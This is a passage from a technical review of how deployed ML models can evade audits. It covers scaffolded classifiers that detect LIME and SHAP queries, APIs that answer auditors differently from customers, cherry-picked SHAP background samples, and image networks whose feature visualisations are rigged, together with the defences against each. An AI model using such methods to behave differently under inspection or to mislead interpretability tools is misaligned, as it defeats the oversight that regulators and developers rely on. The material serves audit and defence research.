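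| Threshold t | LIME with trees: f used | Race first | SHAP with trees: f used | Race first | IME: f used | Race first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85% | 100% | 62% | 71% | 89% | 98% |
| 0.4 | 75% | 100% | 51% | 43% | 82% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 75% | 43% | 21% | 72% | 77% |
| 0.6 | 28% | 0% | 36% | 8% | 63% | 52% |
| 0.7 | 14% | 0% | 31% | 4% | 52% | 25% |

LIME with trees goes from complete success to complete failure between thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, probably because race and the decoy swap ranks at about the same point for every defendant, as in the 2020 experiment. Results near that point are also unstable. At 0.5, race came first for 75 per cent of defendants in this experiment but for all of them in the previous one, with the same set-up.

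Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja conclude that race still ranks first often enough to warn a regulator. This holds for IME but not for LIME with trees at a threshold of 0.6 or more. With SHAP at a threshold of 0.7, race ranked first for about 26 of the 618 defendants. Whether that would warn a regulator depends on how often race ranks first by chance for a model that ignores race.

The stronger argument for realistic queries is that they force an attacker to apply the biased rule to fewer defendants to keep it hidden. With ordinary LIME, the attacker could apply the rule to 98 per cent of defendants without race ever ranking first. With the trees, the attacker had to reduce that share to 28 per cent to hide race equally well. SHAP also benefited, although the rankings did not show it. At a threshold of 0.5, race ranked first about equally often with and without the trees (21 and 22 per cent), but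 the trees cut the share of defendants judged by the biased rule from 80 to 43 per cent.

A comparison of outcomes would still reveal the remaining bias. Suppose the scaffold uses f for 28 per cent of both African-American and other defendants, and ψ predicts 1 half the time. Then 64 per cent of African-American defendants get a 1, compared with 36 per cent of the others.

### Effects on honest models

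*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods such as LIME and SHAP, still names realistic queries as the fix for the 2020 attack. Realistic queries also change the explanations of models that aren't designed to fool the explainer. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja compared the original and modified explanations of four ordinary classifiers. On COMPAS, the tree-based generator changed LIME's value for a feature by 0.08 to 0.12 on average, and SHAP's by 0.01 to 0.03. LIME's changes were smaller on their two other data sets.

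Switching to realistic queries can change an explanation without making it worse, because the original partly described how the model treats people who couldn't exist. But an auditor who switches can't assume that the results are comparable with earlier LIME reports, and the new explanations may describe something different about the model.

The clearest example is Neighbourhood SHAP, introduced in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021). It applies LIME's distance weight, exp(−D²/σ²), to the background records, so σ sets the size of the neighbourhood around the person being explained. Most of the weight then falls on composites of similar people, which detectors were less able to tell from real records as σ got smaller. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues also tested the method on a copy of the COMPAS scaffold. The decoy received no credit,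 and race received a larger share than with Kernel SHAP, but they tested only ten defendants.

In another of their examples, a model predicts how many bicycles people will rent on a very warm day. Ordinary SHAP gives the temperature a positive contribution, because people rent more bicycles on this day than on an average, cooler one. Neighbourhood SHAP gives it a negative contribution, because extra heat puts people off when the day is already hot. Both results are correct, but the two methods use different days for comparison.

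The choice of comparison could decide the result of a discrimination audit. If nearly all of an applicant's neighbours belong to the applicant's own ethnic group, the comparison hardly involves a change of group, so group membership gets little credit even if the model relies on it. As σ approaches zero, all the values also approach zero. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest plotting the values for a range of neighbourhood sizes, which requires no further queries because only the weights change. They also warn that the straight-line distance they used can mislead when there are many features.

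Queries that respect every pattern in the data cause another problem, because the auditor can no longer vary features independently. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues note that SHAP then gives credit to features the model does not use. Take a lender whose model looks only at time in the job and predicts a default risk of 0.2 if it is long and 0.9 if it is short. Half the applicants belong to a minority, and 80 per cent of these have been in their jobs for a short time, compared with 20 per cent of the majority. The model's average answer is 0.55 for all applicants and 0.76 for the minority. For a minority applicant with a short time in the job, the values are

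φ_group = ½(0.76 − 0.55) + ½(0.9 − 0.9) = 0.105,

φ_job = ½(0.9 − 0.55) + ½(0.9 − 0.76) = 0.245.

The model doesn't use group membership, but the explanation gives it almost a third of the credit. If SHAP treated the two features as independent, it would correctly give group membership no credit, but it would have to query the model with unusual combinations of feature values that a detector can recognise.

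### Comparing an answer with its neighbours

An auditor can avoid this dilemma by keeping the standard queries and checking whether the answers make sense. Carmichael and Scheirer take this approach in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*. They assume the auditor sees only final decisions, not probabilities, and has collected a set of real cases.

Their method, KNN-CAD, is a conditional anomaly detector, meaning that it looks for answers that are unusual for the input in question. An odd input is not suspicious in itself, because explainer queries are often odd even when the model is honest. KNN-CAD finds the 15 real cases nearest to the input and looks up the model's answers to them. It divides these neighbours into those with the same answer as the input and those with the other answer, and measures how far away each group is. Carmichael and Scheirer used the distance to the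 farthest member of each group. The score is

score = d_other / (d_other + d_same).

Suppose a lender's model rejects an explainer query. Among the nearest real applicants, the approved ones are up to 1 away from the query and the rejected ones are up to 4 away. The score is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, which is suspicious because the model approved the applicants most similar to the query. If the distances were swapped, the score would be 0.8. A group with no members counts as infinitely far away, so the score is 1 if all the neighbours got the same answer as the query and 0 if none did.

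A scaffold produces many low scores on explainer queries. When LIME slightly alters an African-American defendant's record, many of the nearest real defendants are also African-American, and the biased rule has given each of those a 1. The scaffold's detector sends the altered record to ψ, which uses the decoy feature instead of race. About half the time ψ gives a 0, which conflicts with the 1s given to those neighbours.

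### CAD-Detect

CAD-Detect compares whole sets of scores because a few low scores are weak evidence of a scaffold. Any model can produce them near its decision boundary, where neighbouring inputs get different answers. The auditor stores the model's answers to most of the real cases, scores the remaining real cases against them, and then scores explainer queries made from those remaining cases. CAD-Detect flags the model if the queries score sufficiently lower than the real cases.

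Carmichael and Scheirer compare the two sets by plotting the share of each set's scores that fall below every value from 0 to 1. They then subtract the area under the real cases' curve from the area under the queries' curve. Each area equals one minus the set's average score, so the difference, Δ, is the average score of the real cases minus that of the queries.

The next table shows Δ for biased rules with and without a scaffold. Where an entry has two figures, the first is for one decoy and the second is for two decoys.

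| Data set | LIME, no scaffold | LIME, scaffold | SHAP, no scaffold | SHAP, scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30, 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20, 0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.13, 0.12 |

With SHAP, any alarm threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 would have caught every scaffold without a false alarm, but with LIME, only thresholds from 0.11 to 0.12 would have. LIME's noisy queries lie further from the real cases, so even a model without a scaffold often answers them differently from the nearest real cases.

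A single threshold for all data sets is unreliable for LIME because the range is so narrow. The threshold has to fall between 0.11, the figure for the COMPAS model without a scaffold, and 0.12, the figure for the Communities and Crime scaffolds, and each figure varied by about 0.01 over ten repetitions. If the variations are independent and roughly normal, the model without a scaffold would get the higher figure in about a quarter of repetitions. Carmichael and Scheirer also found the range after seeing all the results, whereas an auditor must choose a threshold without knowing which models have scaffolds.

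Within each data set, the gap is wider, especially on COMPAS. An auditor could therefore train some honest models on the same kind of data, measure their Δ and set a separate threshold for each audit. The absence of false alarms would still need more testing, because each data set had only one model without a scaffold, and each of those models was a simple rule about a single feature.

CAD-Detect's result became stable after about 1,000 queries, a small fraction of the millions that LIME or SHAP sends when it explains a whole test set. On COMPAS, KNN-CAD worked almost as well with 10 per cent of the real cases as with all of them.

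Later results support CAD-Detect as a test for scaffolds specifically. *Crushing the Evidence* (Kumar and Kasyap, 2026) reports that it flagged the scaffolds on all four of the paper's data sets, with Δ between 0.19 and 0.22, but missed models that conceal a feature's influence without switching rules. CAD-Detect measures inconsistency between queries and real cases, so a model that is consistently unfair passes. An auditor still needs explanations or a comparison of outcomes to find out whether the model discriminates.

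### CAD-Defend

CAD-Defend tries to recover the correct explanation from a scaffolded model. It scores each explainer query with KNN-CAD, discards queries that score below a cut-off and generates replacements until there are enough. LIME or SHAP then uses the resulting set to explain the model. With the cut-off of 0.75 that Carmichael and Scheirer used, CAD-Defend would discard the rejected query in the example above.

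The filter keeps the queries on which ψ happens to agree with the model's answers for nearby real people. Those answers came from f, so the remaining data look as though f had produced them. The resulting explanations were close to those LIME and SHAP gave for the biased rule without a scaffold, and the average squared difference in a feature's value was never more than 0.05. The filter barely changed explanations of models without scaffolds.

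It did not always restore the sensitive feature to first place. On Communities and Crime, with LIME and one decoy, the white share of the population appeared in second place more often, but not in first. CAD-Detect still identified this scaffold, so an auditor would have known not to trust the explanation.

### What the auditor still needs

Both defences need real data, the generator to learn from and KNN-CAD to compare with queries. Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge that such data can be expensive or difficult to collect. In the experiments, the auditor's records came from the same collection as the attacker's, which is close to the best case. If an auditor trained a generator on applicants from another region or decade, the queries might differ from the lender's own applicants in ways the lender's detector could learn. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja recommend that the law give inspectors access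 to the training data of sensitive models.

An attacker may also detect an explainer by the pattern of its queries instead of their content, because a burst of hundreds or thousands of queries about near-identical applicants is easy to recognise. Carmichael and Scheirer suggest mixing queries about different people and sending them slowly, but they did not test how well this works.

They also did not study an auditee that cheats only some of the time. Because Δ is a difference between averages, occasional cheating has a proportionally small effect on it. With SHAP and one decoy, the COMPAS scaffold raised Δ from −0.02 to 0.20. If it had hidden the bias in only a tenth of the defendants' explanations, Δ would have been about 0.00, at the bottom of the range of workable thresholds. Cheating on a random tenth would achieve little, because the other nine-tenths would still show the bias. Occasional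 cheating would be more useful to an auditee that could predict which cases the auditor would examine closely.

A positive result from CAD-Detect can also have an innocent cause. Carmichael and Scheirer note that a company might disguise how its model works to protect privacy or to stop competitors from copying it. A positive result is therefore a reason to ask for the code and documents, which would show what the switch is for.

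CAD-Detect also relies on the scaffold answering the auditor's real cases with f, because those answers are the baseline for judging the queries. An auditee that recognised the auditor's account could use ψ for everything sent from it, including the real cases. The answers would then be consistent, so CAD-Detect would not detect the scaffold.

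## Auditing a remote service that may answer auditors differently

An auditor usually examines a remote service through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Using the API requires an account or a key, so the company running the service knows which requests come from the auditor. It can then answer the auditor with one model and its customers with another. Because the account or key identifies the auditor, the company doesn't need a detector to recognise test queries, and making the queries realistic doesn't protect the auditor.

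Auditors interviewed for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) said that companies' control of APIs made investigators distrustful, and that companies often left out details such as how they had sampled the data or which version of a model was running.

Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, note that regulators usually have to tell a platform about an audit in advance. They also cite two disputes over research on Facebook. In one, researchers found inconsistencies in data they had received from Meta, Facebook's owner. In the other, critics of a later study of political polarisation pointed out that the recommendation algorithm had behaved differently before and during the study. Such discrepancies can have causes other than deception, but outsiders have little way of finding out the cause.

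### The bouncer problem

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares online services that explain their own decisions to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames their shoes. Facebook, for example, gives such explanations when it tells users why they are seeing an advertisement. With LIME or SHAP, the auditor runs the explanation method, but with these services the company writes the explanation itself.

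Le Merrer and Trédan require the company's explanation to name conditions that always lead to the decision. If a lender refuses an applicant for having spent less than five years in their job, it must refuse everyone with less than five years. The applicant can check that the condition is true of them and that it fits the decision they received. The attack exploits the fact that they can't check how the lender treats other people.

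Let C be the company's real model. Each record x has a legitimate part x_l, such as time in the job, and a discriminatory part x_d, such as ethnic group. When a request arrives, the company

1. computes the real decision, y = C(x), using both parts;
2. finds another rule, C′, that uses only the legitimate part and gives this person the same decision, so that C′(x_l) = y;
3. returns y with an honest explanation of C′.

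A suitable C′ always exists. The crudest version refuses only people whose legitimate features exactly match this applicant's, but many less suspicious rules also work. Reversing every answer of a rule that accepts this applicant produces a rule that refuses them, so exactly half of all possible rules on the legitimate features are suitable.

Le Merrer and Trédan also wrote a procedure for decision trees. It deletes every question about a discriminatory feature and keeps the branch that the applicant followed, so the explanation is true of the applicant but doesn't mention the feature. Suppose a lender's tree first asks which group an applicant belongs to, then requires five years in the job from the minority and one year from the majority. The lender refuses a minority applicant with three years and gives the explanation "less than five years in your job". It grants a loan to a majority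 applicant with three years and gives the explanation "at least one year in your job".

A single explanation from a remote service can't show that the service doesn't discriminate. This is true even if the explanation method is sound, because the company can apply it correctly to a model other than the one that made the decision.

### Searching for contradictions

The two applicants could expose the lender by comparing their letters. They have spent the same time in their jobs but received different decisions, so no single rule about time in the job can explain both. Le Merrer and Trédan call two records with the same legitimate features but different decisions an incoherent pair. They proved that every model that uses a discriminatory feature has at least one such pair and that other models have none. Finding a pair therefore proves that the model uses a discriminatory feature, but an auditor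 who finds none can rule this out only after trying every possible input.

To estimate how long a search might take, they trained 30 small neural networks on the German Credit data. They treated employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner as discriminatory features. For each network, they took 50 applicants, gave each one the discriminatory features of each of the other 49 in turn, and counted how often the decision changed.

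If each independent test has probability p of revealing a contradiction, an auditor who runs n tests finds none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Reducing this probability to 1 per cent or less takes n ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p) tests.

| Feature replaced | Decisions that changed | Tests needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 |
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 1,704 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 |
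| Foreigner | 2.27% | 201 |
| All four together | 4.25% | 107 |

Le Merrer and Trédan give higher counts, from 160 to 2,555, but these correspond to 99.9 per cent confidence, not the 99 per cent they state.

They conclude that an isolated user has little hope of spotting the attack. That is fair for one person with one loan application, but a regulator could easily run a hundred or even a thousand tests. The networks were also ordinary credit models, not trained to discriminate, so the features had little influence on their decisions, which is partly why those decisions rarely changed.

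Stronger discrimination is easier to find. Suppose that anyone the lender accepts from the disadvantaged group would also be accepted as a member of the other group. In that case, Le Merrer and Trédan's formula for the chance of a contradiction reduces to

P(contradiction) = b · (1 − α),

where b is the acceptance rate in the favoured group and α is the other group's rate divided by b. American employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. With b = 0.5 and α = 0.8, one test in ten yields a contradiction, and 44 tests are enough for 99 per cent confidence.

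Getting honest answers to the tests is harder. A company can limit the number of requests or block accounts that send too many. Testers may not know all the features a service uses, and Le Merrer and Trédan cite a count of up to 893 features for advertising on Facebook. If two profiles differ in a feature the tester has overlooked, a difference in the decisions may be legitimate. A company that suspects a test can also remember its earlier answers and repeat them whenever the same source sends a profile with the same legitimate features. The tester would then find no contradictions, even though real applicants with the same legitimate features still received different decisions.

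### Manipulation-proof audits

A company can also answer an audit truthfully, pass it and then change its model. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, asked how many queries an auditor needs if the result is to hold after such a change. They measured fairness by demographic parity, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

μ(h) = P(h(x) = 1 | group 1) − P(h(x) = 1 | group 0).

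If the model stays the same, a random sample from each group is enough. The sample size grows with 1/ε², where ε is the margin of error, and doesn't depend on how many customers the company has.

To make the result last, Yan and Zhang assume that the auditor knows H, the class of models from which the company chose, such as all linear classifiers. After the auditor queries a set of inputs S, only the models in H that agree with every answer remain possible. An audit is ε-manipulation-proof if every remaining model has a μ within ε of the auditor's estimate. The company can then switch to any model in H that gives the same answers on S, and the estimate is still within ε of the new model's μ.

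Guarding against later changes to the model can take many more queries. In a version of Yan and Zhang's example, the model refuses everyone in group 0, group 1 has 10,000 members, and the auditor wants to know μ to within 0.25. If the model stays the same, 24 random queries give 90 per cent confidence. If the class contains every possible combination of decisions for group 1, the auditor can't infer any member's decision from the answers about others. The company could later reverse all the decisions the auditor hasn't seen, so the auditor would have to query at least 5,000 people.

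An audit needs far fewer queries when the auditor knows that the model belongs to a narrow class. Suppose the auditor knows that a lender approves everyone above some income and refuses everyone below it. The auditor can sort 1,000 customers by income, start in the middle, and halve the remaining range with each answer. Ten queries are enough to find the cut-off, which determines the decision for every customer.

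Yan and Zhang generalised this idea. Their auditor keeps track of which models are still possible and picks the query that leaves the fewest further queries in the worst case. It stops once all the remaining models have values of μ within 2ε of one another and reports the midpoint. No deterministic method needs fewer queries in the worst case, but choosing each query takes too much computation to be practical. They also designed a randomised method that is feasible for classes such as linear models and needs only moderately more queries.

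Audits can require many queries even when the company doesn't manipulate its answers. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves a minimum number of queries for audits that compare several groups in this setting.

The definition of "manipulation-proof" is narrower than the term suggests. It covers a company that changes its model while keeping its answers to the audited inputs the same, but not one that gives the auditor and a customer different answers for the same record. The auditor can later repeat some of the queries to check whether the company has kept to its answers, but this check is useless if the company recognises the auditor.

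### Why flexible models are harder to audit

Modern models often belong to very broad classes, which is where Yan and Zhang's method has least to offer. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, worked out what remains of the guarantee if a model can produce any combination of decisions. The values of μ that are still possible after the audit then span a range of

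2 − (s₁ + s₀),

where s₁ and s₀ are the shares of the two groups that the auditor has queried. Since μ lies between −1 and 1, the range is 2 before the audit starts. Querying a tenth of each group reduces it only to 1.8. If the auditor found equal approval rates of 50 per cent in both samples, the real difference could still be anything from −0.9 to 0.9 after a change of model.

The formula doesn't depend on which people the auditor chose or in what order, so a clever strategy gives no better guarantee than picking people at random from each group. The same is true if the auditor doesn't know what kind of model the company uses, because the auditor then can't rule out any combination of decisions.

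No real model can produce every combination of answers, but many can fit arbitrary answers on a limited number of records and still predict well on the rest. Godinot and colleagues proved that random sampling is also the best available strategy for auditing such models. In a simulation with 1,000 possible inputs and a model that could memorise 500 answers, even the best choice of 300 queries left a range of about 1.

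They then tested four kinds of model on data about students, criminal defendants and incomes, trying 500 settings and letting the auditor query a tenth of each data set. They measured a model's capacity by how well it could fit random labels, and found that the remaining range grew with capacity. Linear models left a very small range on the two larger data sets. Flexible models based on decision trees left a range close to the maximum on the income and student data. The student data covers only 395 people, so even simple models could fit enough of the records to become hard to audit.

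These ranges describe the limits of a guarantee and do not predict what companies will do. The extreme cases include models that approve everyone in one group and nobody in the other, which would cost a lender money and attract attention. An auditor who can assume that the company wants accurate decisions has information that the formula leaves out. Godinot and colleagues conclude instead that regulators should get more than black-box access.

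### What the auditor already knows

The 2025 paper by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assumes that a company's model is reasonably accurate. It drops Yan and Zhang's assumption that the company answers truthfully during the audit, and instead assumes that the company recognises every audit query, sees them all at once and may change any answer before replying.

The auditor checks whether the answers treat the groups equally and whether they are believable for a model that does this job. The second check requires an independent idea of what good answers look like, which Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call a prior. It might come from a public data set or from another model for the same task.

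A public prior doesn't work, because a company that knows which sets of answers the auditor would find believable can pick one that is also fair. The proof applies however sophisticated the prior is. The proposed alternative is a private collection of cases for which the auditor knows the right answer, such as posts that a moderation system ought to let through. If the company gets too many of these wrong, the auditor rejects its replies as dishonest.

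The company's best response is to equalise the groups by changing as few answers as possible. Developers already use methods for doing this to make unfair models fairer, and a dishonest company can apply them to the audit answers alone.

Changing answers to look fair reduces the company's measured accuracy less when the task is hard. Suppose an audit covers 1,000 people in two groups of equal size, and the real model approves 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other. The company has to change 100 answers to make the rates equal, and it will choose the people about whom the model is least certain. On a hard task, the model might have a 60 per cent chance of being right about each of them. Changing those answers then adds about 20 errors and raises the error rate by 2 percentage points, which the auditor might easily attribute to a slightly worse model. On an easy task, where the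 model has a 95 per cent chance of being right about each of these people, the same changes add about 90 errors.

If the correct answers already favour both groups equally, making the company's answers fair also brings them closer to the auditor's labels. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that their test cannot detect the manipulation in this case.

They tested the method on Minnesota census records, where models predicted who was employed, and on celebrity photographs, where models predicted features such as smiling. Depending on the task, the company could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. For smiling, which is easy to recognise, the difference it could hide fell towards zero as the auditor used more labelled examples, up to 5,000. In the other tasks, some unfairness stayed hidden however many examples the auditor had.

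The method also needs correct answers, which may not exist. For example, nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan. The method suits content moderation better, because an auditor can write posts that clearly break no rule.

### Comparing audit answers with users' answers

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known real case of a product that behaved differently under inspection. Their software used signals such as steering wheel position, speed and engine running time to detect an official laboratory test, and ran the pollution controls fully only then. Researchers at West Virginia University drove some of the cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment and measured far higher nitrogen oxide emissions than in the laboratory. Volkswagen admitted the deception in 2015. The European Union later added a road test to the laboratory test for new models.

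Using an online service as a customer would is the equivalent of a road test. In *On the relevance of APIs facing fairwashed audits*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) studied an auditor who has access to a company's API and also scrapes its public website, using a program to copy what the pages show. They assume that the company can falsify the API's answers but shows its real behaviour on the website, so the auditor looks for inconsistencies between the two.

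If the auditor can check every answer from the API against the website, the website already contains what the audit needs, and the API is unnecessary. The API is therefore needed only for information that the auditor can't work out from the website, and the auditor has to take that information on trust.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues illustrated the first situation with a simulated video platform that paid a privileged third of its 1,000 creators ten times as much per view as the rest. The API reported each creator's popularity and earnings, and the auditor could also calculate both from the views and payment rates on the website. The API and website data gave the same fairness score, 0.776, just below the required 0.8.

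Most real audits fall between these extremes. Scraping is slow, websites try to block it, and the pages may leave out a feature such as the customer's gender. An auditor can then measure fairness mainly through the API and use the website for spot checks. In a later version of the paper, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues worked out how many spot checks this takes.

In one simulation, a service that predicts incomes gave women a favourable result at only 0.24 times the rate for men. Its API hid this by changing 32 per cent of women's unfavourable results, which was enough to raise the ratio to 0.8. The auditor guessed gender from the last letters of French first names, which was right 94.2 per cent of the time. Because wrong guesses would cause some mismatches between the API and the website, the auditor reported manipulation only if there were more mismatches than these errors could plausibly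 explain. With 127 checks in an audit of 750 queries, the auditor detected the manipulation 70 per cent of the time. More checks improved detection but left fewer queries for measuring fairness.

The auditor must estimate the error rate of the guesses independently, because a company that supplied the figure could overstate it enough to make its manipulation look like expected errors.

A mismatch can also arise without cheating. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) compared AI-generated product recommendations from APIs with those that consumers see. They differed in whether they displayed sources, which websites they cited and the mix of sources within an answer. An audit through the API would be accurate about the API but mislead consumers about the product they use. A language model's developer can avoid some of this uncertainty by directly comparing the model's behavior in tests and in production.

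The comparison fails if the company recognises the auditor on the website as well, because both sources then give the same false picture. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest changing internet addresses and imitating human browsing. Le Merrer and Trédan suggest that users pool their observations, and cite a study of Uber's surge pricing that used 43 accounts. Records from real customers are harder to falsify, because the company would have to treat those customers well to deceive the auditor. But customers who volunteer may differ from those who don't, and pooling their records raises privacy questions.

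### A biased background sample

A company can mislead an auditor even when every answer from its model is genuine. SHAP compares the records it explains with a set of background records, and the company may be the only source of these. Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) showed in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* that a company can make a biased model look much less biased by carefully choosing the background records.

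In one scenario, the auditor already knows that the model favours one group, and the company replies that the difference comes from legitimate features that are more common in that group. To check this, the auditor computes SHAP values for members of the disadvantaged group, using members of the favoured group as the background, and averages them for each feature. The averages add up to the difference between the groups' mean scores, so each one is the part of that difference attributed to its feature. A large value for the sensitive feature means that the model relies on it directly. The company cites privacy and hands over only a sample of records from each group.

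The sample can change the result. Suppose a lender's model gives everyone a default risk of 0.2, except minority applicants without a guarantor, who get 0.9. The auditor wants to explain the score of one of these applicants.

| Background record | Its score | Credit to group | Credit to guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, no guarantor | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Majority, guarantor | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

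If half the majority applicants have guarantors, the correct average credit to the group feature is 0.525. The company reduces the reported average to 0.35 by sending only records with guarantors. All the background records have the same score, so an auditor who compares the sample's scores with those of the whole majority group will find no difference.

Laberge and colleagues automated this choice. For each possible background record j, the company computes φⱼ, the average credit that the sensitive feature gets when j is the comparison. It then finds sampling weights ωⱼ that minimise

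s · Σ ωⱼφⱼ + λ · W(ω).

Here s is the sign of the honest value, 1 or −1, so the first term pushes that value towards zero. W(ω) measures how far the model's scores on the weighted records have moved from its scores on all of them, and λ sets how much the company cares about going unnoticed. The company also runs the statistical tests the auditor is likely to use and discards weights that those tests would flag too often.

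They made 46 such attacks on models trained on four data sets, with samples of 200 records. The typical attack reduced the sensitive feature's value by about 90 per cent on COMPAS and a Portuguese bank's marketing data, and by about half on American income data and Communities and Crime. The auditor had the model's scores for everyone in the company's data and compared them with the scores in the samples using two standard tests, which consistently failed to reveal the fraud.

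CAD-Detect would not detect this attack, because the model follows the same rule throughout. An auditor who could see the features of all the records might notice that the sample contained too many guarantors. The simplest remedy is for the auditor to draw the sample, but the company rules this out on privacy grounds. The attack as published also works on only one sensitive feature at a time and only on the usual form of SHAP, which treats features as independent.

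### Cryptographic proofs

Le Merrer and Trédan called for protocols that would let customers verify an explanation without trusting the company. *ExpProof* (2025) provides one for LIME. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which prove that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true, so the company can keep its model's weights secret.

Before it serves any customers, the company publishes the type of model and the LIME settings. It also publishes two commitments, one to the weights and one to the random numbers that LIME will use. A commitment hides these values but prevents the company from changing them later. For each customer's record x, the company returns a decision, an explanation and a proof. The proof establishes that the committed weights produce this decision for x and that LIME produces this explanation from the same weights and the committed random numbers.

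This rules out the bouncer's trick of explaining a different model to each customer. The company also can't rerun LIME with new random numbers until it gets a convenient explanation. If both customers and auditors check proofs against the same commitment, the company can't switch models between them unnoticed.

The proof does not show that the explanation describes the model well. A company could commit to a scaffolded classifier, since that is also a fixed model, and the proof would be valid even though the explanation was misleading. Because the type of model is public, an auditor might notice a separate detector, but a neural network could learn the same switching behavior in its weights.

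A proof also does not cover decisions that come without one. A company could use the committed model for auditors and for customers who ask for a proof, and another model for everyone else. Customers can check that the record in the proof matches what they submitted, but they cannot check values that the company calculated about them, such as an internal credit score. If the company alters such a value before it reaches the model, the proof will be valid for the altered record.

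A similar protocol could stop a company from handpicking SHAP's background sample by requiring it to prove that it drew the sample at random from a committed data set. The proof would not show that the data set describes the company's real customers, so an auditor would still have to compare the data set with records from another source.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues wrote in 2025 that cryptographic audits were more intrusive and technically restrictive than ordinary queries and had not yet been adopted. These audits also need the company's cooperation, so a regulator would probably have to require them.

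## Image networks that process explanations and photographs differently

A regulator with the power to demand cryptographic proofs could also demand the model itself. The auditor could then run it on their own computer, where the company can't replace it with another model or recognise the auditor's account, and examine its internal activity directly. But most methods of examining that activity still involve feeding the network inputs, which can be as artificial as LIME's queries. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built image networks that respond normally to photographs but mislead an auditor who uses a standard inspection method.

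### Feature visualisation

An image network consists of many units, each of which computes a number, its activation, from the image. Feature visualisation is a way of finding out what a unit responds to. Researchers start with random noise, change every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the unit's activation, and repeat this many times. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes each step as

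x ← x + η · ∂f(x)/∂x,

where x is the image, f(x) is the unit's activation and η sets the size of the step. The weights stay fixed and only the image changes. For a unit that responds to feathers, the result is usually a strange picture full of feathers. Researchers often shift, rotate and rescale the image at random between steps, because the plain procedure tends to produce fine patterns that nobody can interpret.

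### The added circuit

Geirhos and colleagues started with Inception-V1, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and has one unit per class in its last layer. They wanted a new unit, A, that would respond to feathers in photographs but whose visualisation would show a doughnut.

They used the existing doughnut unit D, the existing feather unit F and a detector E. The detector is a small separate network that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a feature visualisation. Three new units combine them:

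B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

Here k is a constant at least as large as any activation of D or F. The table shows how the circuit works with k = 20 and invented activations.

| Input | D | F | E | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Photograph of a doughnut | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random noise | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
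| Finished visualisation | 15 | 1 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |

A equals F for photographs, but it equals D for noise and every image the visualisation procedure makes from it. Each step that increases A therefore also increases D, and the noise gradually turns into an image of a doughnut. The few extra units implement the same design as the scaffolded classifier of 2020.

The detector's task is easy because the visualisations don't resemble photographs at any stage of the procedure. Geirhos and colleagues trained it on about 1.28 million photographs and 472,500 finished and unfinished visualisations. It correctly classified 99.49 per cent of new images, including visualisations of units not used in its training. Turning off the random shifts and rotations changed the visualisations substantially but did not reduce the detector's accuracy.

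They then built a copy of the circuit for every unit in the last layer, so that each unit's visualisation showed what a different unit responds to. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. The network with the circuit also gave the same answer as the original for 98.6 per cent of photographs of objects that belong to none of the 1,000 classes. In another version, they stored the Mona Lisa in the weights of a new unit that replaced D, and the visualisation showed the painting.

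An auditor who visualised only the final units would have no reason to doubt these pictures, but Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that visualising D and F as well would show that both still had their original visualisations. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) say in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* that the extra parts are also conspicuous in the network's design.

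### Attacks without a detector

Geirhos and colleagues' second method, which needs no detector, adds a second term to a unit's output and sets a threshold so high that no photograph in the training data activates the new term. Feature visualisation pushes activations far above any that photographs produce, so it crosses the threshold, and the new term then determines the picture. Geirhos and colleagues gave all 512 units in one layer of another network, ResNet-50, nearly identical visualisations with no change in accuracy. An auditor could avoid being misled by stopping the visualisation at a lower activation, but an attacker who expected this could adapt.

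Bareeva and colleagues left the design of the network alone and changed only its weights. Their attack relies on knowing roughly where the visualisation procedure starts. They pick a target picture and consider all the images on the straight paths from typical starting noise to the target. On these images, they train the unit's activation to follow

f(q) = C − (γ/2) · ‖q_target − q‖²,

where q describes the image and C and γ are constants. This function is a smooth hill with its peak at the target. Its gradient always points to the peak, so each step of size ε multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − εγ. With εγ = 0.1, fifty steps reduce the distance to about half a per cent of what it was. A second training goal keeps the network's activations on real photographs close to their original values.

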